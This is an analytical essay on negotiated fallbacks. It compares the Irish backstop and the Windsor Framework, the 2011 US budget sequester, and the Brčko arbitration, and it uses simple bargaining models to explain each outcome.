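The backstop was the fallback for future trade talks, but it would exist only if Parliament approved the treaty that contained it. Without that approval, the fallback was for the UK to leave with no treaty, which risked the border checks that the backstop was meant to prevent. MPs voted against this outcome too, but their vote did not change the legal default, as the Institute for Government points out. They considered other options on 27 March and 1 April, but none won a majority. The UK and the EU postponed the exit date three times instead of choosing between the backstop and no deal.

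### From backstop to consent vote

Boris Johnson replaced May in July 2019 and that October negotiated a new protocol, which dropped the UK-wide customs territory. *Brexit deal the Northern Ireland protocol* (2019) explains that Northern Ireland would still follow most EU customs rules and many single-market rules for goods, and that customs checks would apply between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. Johnson chose between the two promises of 2017 by keeping the land border open and accepting a trade border in the Irish Sea.

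The new protocol would apply whatever happened in the trade talks, so it was no longer a fallback. After Johnson won an election in December 2019, MPs backed the implementing bill by 358 to 234, and the UK left the EU on 31 January 2020. Much of the harm fell on Northern Ireland's unionists, who were not a party to the talks between London and Brussels. As in Treutlein's three-player example, two parties had made a deal that left the third worse off.

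In return, the Northern Ireland Assembly gained a periodic vote on whether the main trade articles should continue. The Political Quarterly sets out the possible results:

- If a simple majority consents, the next vote comes after four years.
- If the majority has cross-community support, meaning enough support among both unionists and nationalists, the next vote comes after eight years.
- If the Assembly withholds consent, the articles lapse after two years.

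The voting rule affects who benefits from disagreement. Because a simple majority is enough to keep the arrangements, unionists cannot end them on their own, even if almost all of them object. In 2023 the UK and the EU eased the checks and renamed the arrangements the Windsor Framework. The Assembly approved them on 10 December 2024 by 48 votes to 36, according to Holywell Trust's *A refresher on the Windsor Framework* (2024). Benn (2024), in *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, confirmed that the motion lacked cross-community support, so the next vote is due in 2028. The articles therefore cannot lapse through this procedure until about the end of 2030.

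The framework remains in force but is still disputed. Assembly members can also use a procedure called the Stormont Brake to ask the UK government to stop a changed EU rule from applying. In November 2026, 34 members used it against reforms to the EU customs code. All but one belonged to unionist parties (Poots, 2026). The Northern Ireland Secretary refused the request on 18 November. Bryant (2026) argued in *Stormont Brake* that the request did not fully meet the legal criteria and that the reforms would simplify customs for traders.

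Two days later, the two sides promised in the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) to protect the framework's "vital role" in avoiding a hard border. A new agreement on food, plants and animals, due to apply from 1 March 2028, should reduce controls at the sea border. Business Quarter's *Northern Ireland faces fewer trade checks* (2026) reports a government estimate that it could remove 90% of the relevant checks. But those goods are only part of the problem. *Mapping the Windsor Framework and UK-EU Reset* (Doherty, 2026) finds that they are the subject of about 18 of the 47 categories of EU law in the framework's annex on goods. The others include medicines, chemicals and toys.

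Outsiders had little influence on the choice of fallback. The 2018 treaty provided for an arbitration panel, but the panel would have applied the backstop, not designed a fairer one. City AM's *Brexit legal advice* reports Cox's view that the UK would struggle to persuade such a panel that there were other ways to keep the border open.

### The 2011 budget sequester

In the summer of 2011 the US government was about to reach its legal borrowing limit. Republicans, who controlled the House of Representatives, demanded spending cuts in exchange for raising the limit. President Barack Obama and the Democrats wanted part of the deficit reduction to come from higher taxes. The two sides settled some of the dispute in the Budget Control Act, which Obama signed on 2 August, and left the rest to a committee.

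In *The Budget Control Act of 2011*, Labonte and Levit (2011) put the savings from the Act's limits on annual spending at $917 billion over ten years. The Act also gave a committee of six members from each party until 23 November to find at least $1.5 trillion more. If Congress enacted less than $1.2 trillion of savings, automatic cuts known as the sequester would make up the difference from January 2013.

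The law assumed that 18% of the $1.2 trillion would come from lower interest payments, which left $984 billion to be cut if the committee produced nothing. Spread over nine years, this came to about $109 billion a year, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security pensions and Medicaid, which provides health care for people on low incomes, were exempt. Cuts to Medicare, the health programme for older people, could not exceed 2%.

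The negotiators wanted the committee to succeed, so they picked cuts that both sides disliked. Democrats had sought automatic tax increases to put pressure on Republicans, but Republicans refused. The negotiators instead used defence cuts to put pressure on Republicans and cuts to domestic programmes to put pressure on Democrats. White House aides proposed the mechanism, and congressional leaders of both parties accepted it.

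An equal split was also easy to agree on. It had a precedent in a 1985 deficit law, whose automatic cuts likewise fell half on defence and half elsewhere. Equal cuts gave both sides more reason to avoid a breakdown without giving either a bargaining advantage. The negotiators could verify that the dollar amounts were equal, but not that the two parties would find the cuts equally painful. The precedent also gave little reason to expect the cuts to last, because Congress had relaxed the 1985 law's targets after two years and replaced them in 1990.

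The committee gave up on 21 November 2011. Its leaders said in a statement, printed in Budget Counsel's *Joint Committees of Congress*, that they could not reach a bipartisan agreement before the deadline. *United States Congress Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction* attributes the failure to a partisan split over tax increases.

A harsh fallback produces a deal only if each side finds some available compromise less bad. A Republican who disliked the sequester's defence cuts but had promised never to raise taxes could still prefer the cuts to breaking that promise. A Democrat who disliked the sequester might likewise have preferred it to a deal that cut Medicare more deeply and left taxes alone.

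The sequester was also a distant threat. If negotiators failed to agree in November 2011, no cuts would take effect for more than 13 months, and a presidential election would come first. Suppose that two parties are dividing 14 units, and the winner of the election will later get 9.5 and the loser 4.5. If each is 80% sure that it will win, each expects 8.5 from waiting. Even if both think there is a 10% chance that waiting will end in the sequester, which leaves both with nothing, each still expects 7.65. Together they would need more than 15 units to settle now, but only 14 are available, so they wait. If they thought the chance of the sequester was above 18%, they could agree on an equal split.

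The committee's failure would not bring back the immediate threat of default, which had been the most frightening consequence of failing to agree. The Act let the government borrow at least $2.1 trillion more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*, and opponents would probably have needed two-thirds of each chamber to stop it. The committee's success could make the increase somewhat larger. The August talks had produced a deal under the threat of default, but the November talks, held under the threat of later spending cuts, did not.

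### Whether Congress kept to its own threat

Obama said that he would veto any attempt simply to cancel the cuts. This made the threat more credible, because Congress would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override him. But Congress and the president could still change the law whenever they agreed, and they did so repeatedly:

| Law | Effect on the cuts |
|---|---|
| American Taxpayer Relief Act, January 2013 | Delayed the start by two months and reduced the 2013 cuts by $24 billion, to about $85 billion |
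| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | Raised the spending limits by about $63 billion over 2014 and 2015 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | Raised them by $80 billion over 2016 and 2017 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | Raised them by nearly $300 billion over 2018 and 2019 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | Raised them by about $320 billion over 2020 and 2021 |

The threatened sequester did take effect, on 1 March 2013, and it shaped later bargaining. The 2013 and 2015 laws divided the extra money equally between defence and other programmes, as the sequester had divided the cuts. Lawmakers paid for part of the increases by extending the Medicare cuts and some others beyond 2021. By 2018 the increases were larger than the $109 billion a year that the sequester was supposed to save.

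No outsider helped choose the sequester or could hold the parties to it. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of Automatic Budget Enforcement Procedures* supplied figures, and the president's budget office applied the cuts, but neither could stop Congress from changing the cuts. Unlike the players in Nash's threat model, the parties could negotiate their way out of the threat they had made, and both knew this from the start.

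### The Brčko arbitration

Brčko lies on the Sava river in northern Bosnia, at the narrowest point of the territory that Serb forces held when the war ended. The town connected the two halves of Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of the country. Most of the area's pre-war residents were Bosniaks and Croats, and many of them had been driven out. The Federation that represented those two groups wanted the area back. Each side considered the town too important to give up.

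At the peace talks in Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995, a dispute over the boundary around Brčko threatened a nearly complete settlement. The parties agreed to submit it to binding arbitration. They had not settled how large the disputed area was, because the agreement referred to a map that nobody had attached, according to a report held by Refworld, the UN refugee agency's document library. Each side appointed one arbitrator, and the International Court of Justice appointed the third, the American lawyer Roberts Owen, who presided.

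Arbitration can appeal to parties who would reject any particular compromise. Suppose that the rest of the peace agreement is worth 10 to each side, and Brčko is worth another 4 to whoever gets it. If they share Brčko equally, each gets 12. If each is 70% sure that an arbitrator will rule in its favour, each expects 12.8 and prefers arbitration. Overconfidence helps them to sign a deal here, whereas in the budget example it led both sides to refuse one. It causes trouble later, when the ruling disappoints at least one side.

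Dayton also included a temporary fallback. Until the tribunal ruled, the existing administration would stay in place, which left the town in Serb hands. Republika Srpska therefore benefited from delay. The tribunal was supposed to decide by 14 December 1996, postponed its decision by two months, and then took more than two further years. *The Brčko Final Award of 5 March 1999* (2004) summarises its three awards:

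| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 14 February 1997 | No boundary, but interim international supervision of the area |
| 15 March 1998 | An extension of the interim arrangements |
| 5 March 1999 | A permanent self-governing district, independent of both Republika Srpska and the Federation |

Postponing a final decision allowed the tribunal to watch how the parties behaved under supervision. The Brcko Arbitral Tribunal's *Final Award* (1999) includes sections on how Bosniaks and Croats were discouraged from returning and Serbs from leaving. Continued obstruction therefore seems to have been part of the case for taking the area away from both administrations.

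The final award made the Brčko district a condominium, which belonged to both sides at once and which neither governed alone. An international Supervisor would set the timetable and, after consulting the parties, resolve any practical questions the award left open. If one side obstructed the award, the tribunal could give the district to the other, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Boundary Demarcation*.

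When one side breaks an agreement, Miller and Watson's players likewise switch to the fallback that favours the other side, but they impose this punishment themselves. In Brčko an outsider would have imposed it, with international troops in the country. The Peace Accords Matrix, a research database on peace agreements, counts the boundary provision as fully implemented in 1999. The district began work in 2000, and the Supervisor suspended supervision in 2012 without formally abolishing the post.

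The parties agreed on a procedure at Dayton and left the outcome open. They could do this because an outsider had the authority to decide and other outsiders were willing to enforce the decision. A mediator could have suggested a shared district in 1995, but either side could have refused it.

### Comparing the three

| | Irish backstop | Budget sequester | Brčko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the fallback | UK and EU negotiators | The president and congressional leaders | An arbitral tribunal that the parties had accepted |
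| Which side it favoured | The EU, according to British critics | Neither, by design | Republika Srpska until the awards, then neither |
| Who could change it | The UK and the EU, only by agreement | Congress and the president, by passing a new law | The tribunal |
| What happened | Parliament rejected it and a new protocol replaced it | It took effect late and lawmakers then eased it | The tribunal created a shared district |

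The sequester was the easiest of these fallbacks to agree on because it treated the parties evenly, at least in dollars, and they could undo it later. The backstop appeared to favour one side and the UK could not leave it unilaterally, so British politicians fought over it as if it were the final settlement. This suggests that a fallback the parties can easily undo is easier to accept but puts less pressure on them to reach a deal. The parties in Brčko avoided this trade-off only by giving the decision to someone else.

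Three cases are too few to show that this trade-off is general. The negotiations also differed in their stakes, deadlines and number of groups involved, any of which might explain the results. International troops may have mattered more in Brčko than the design of the award, and many MPs would have voted against May's deal even without a backstop.

No one observed the same talks under a different fallback. The congressional committee might have failed without a sequester, or succeeded if failure had triggered the cuts the next morning. A backstop with an expiry date might have passed the Commons, but the Irish government might then have refused to sign.

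Another problem is that all three cases are well known because the fallback caused trouble or needed unusual mechanisms. Journalists and historians have little reason to write about negotiators who quietly agree on a fallback and then reach a deal without using it, so such successes could be common and still be almost absent from the record.
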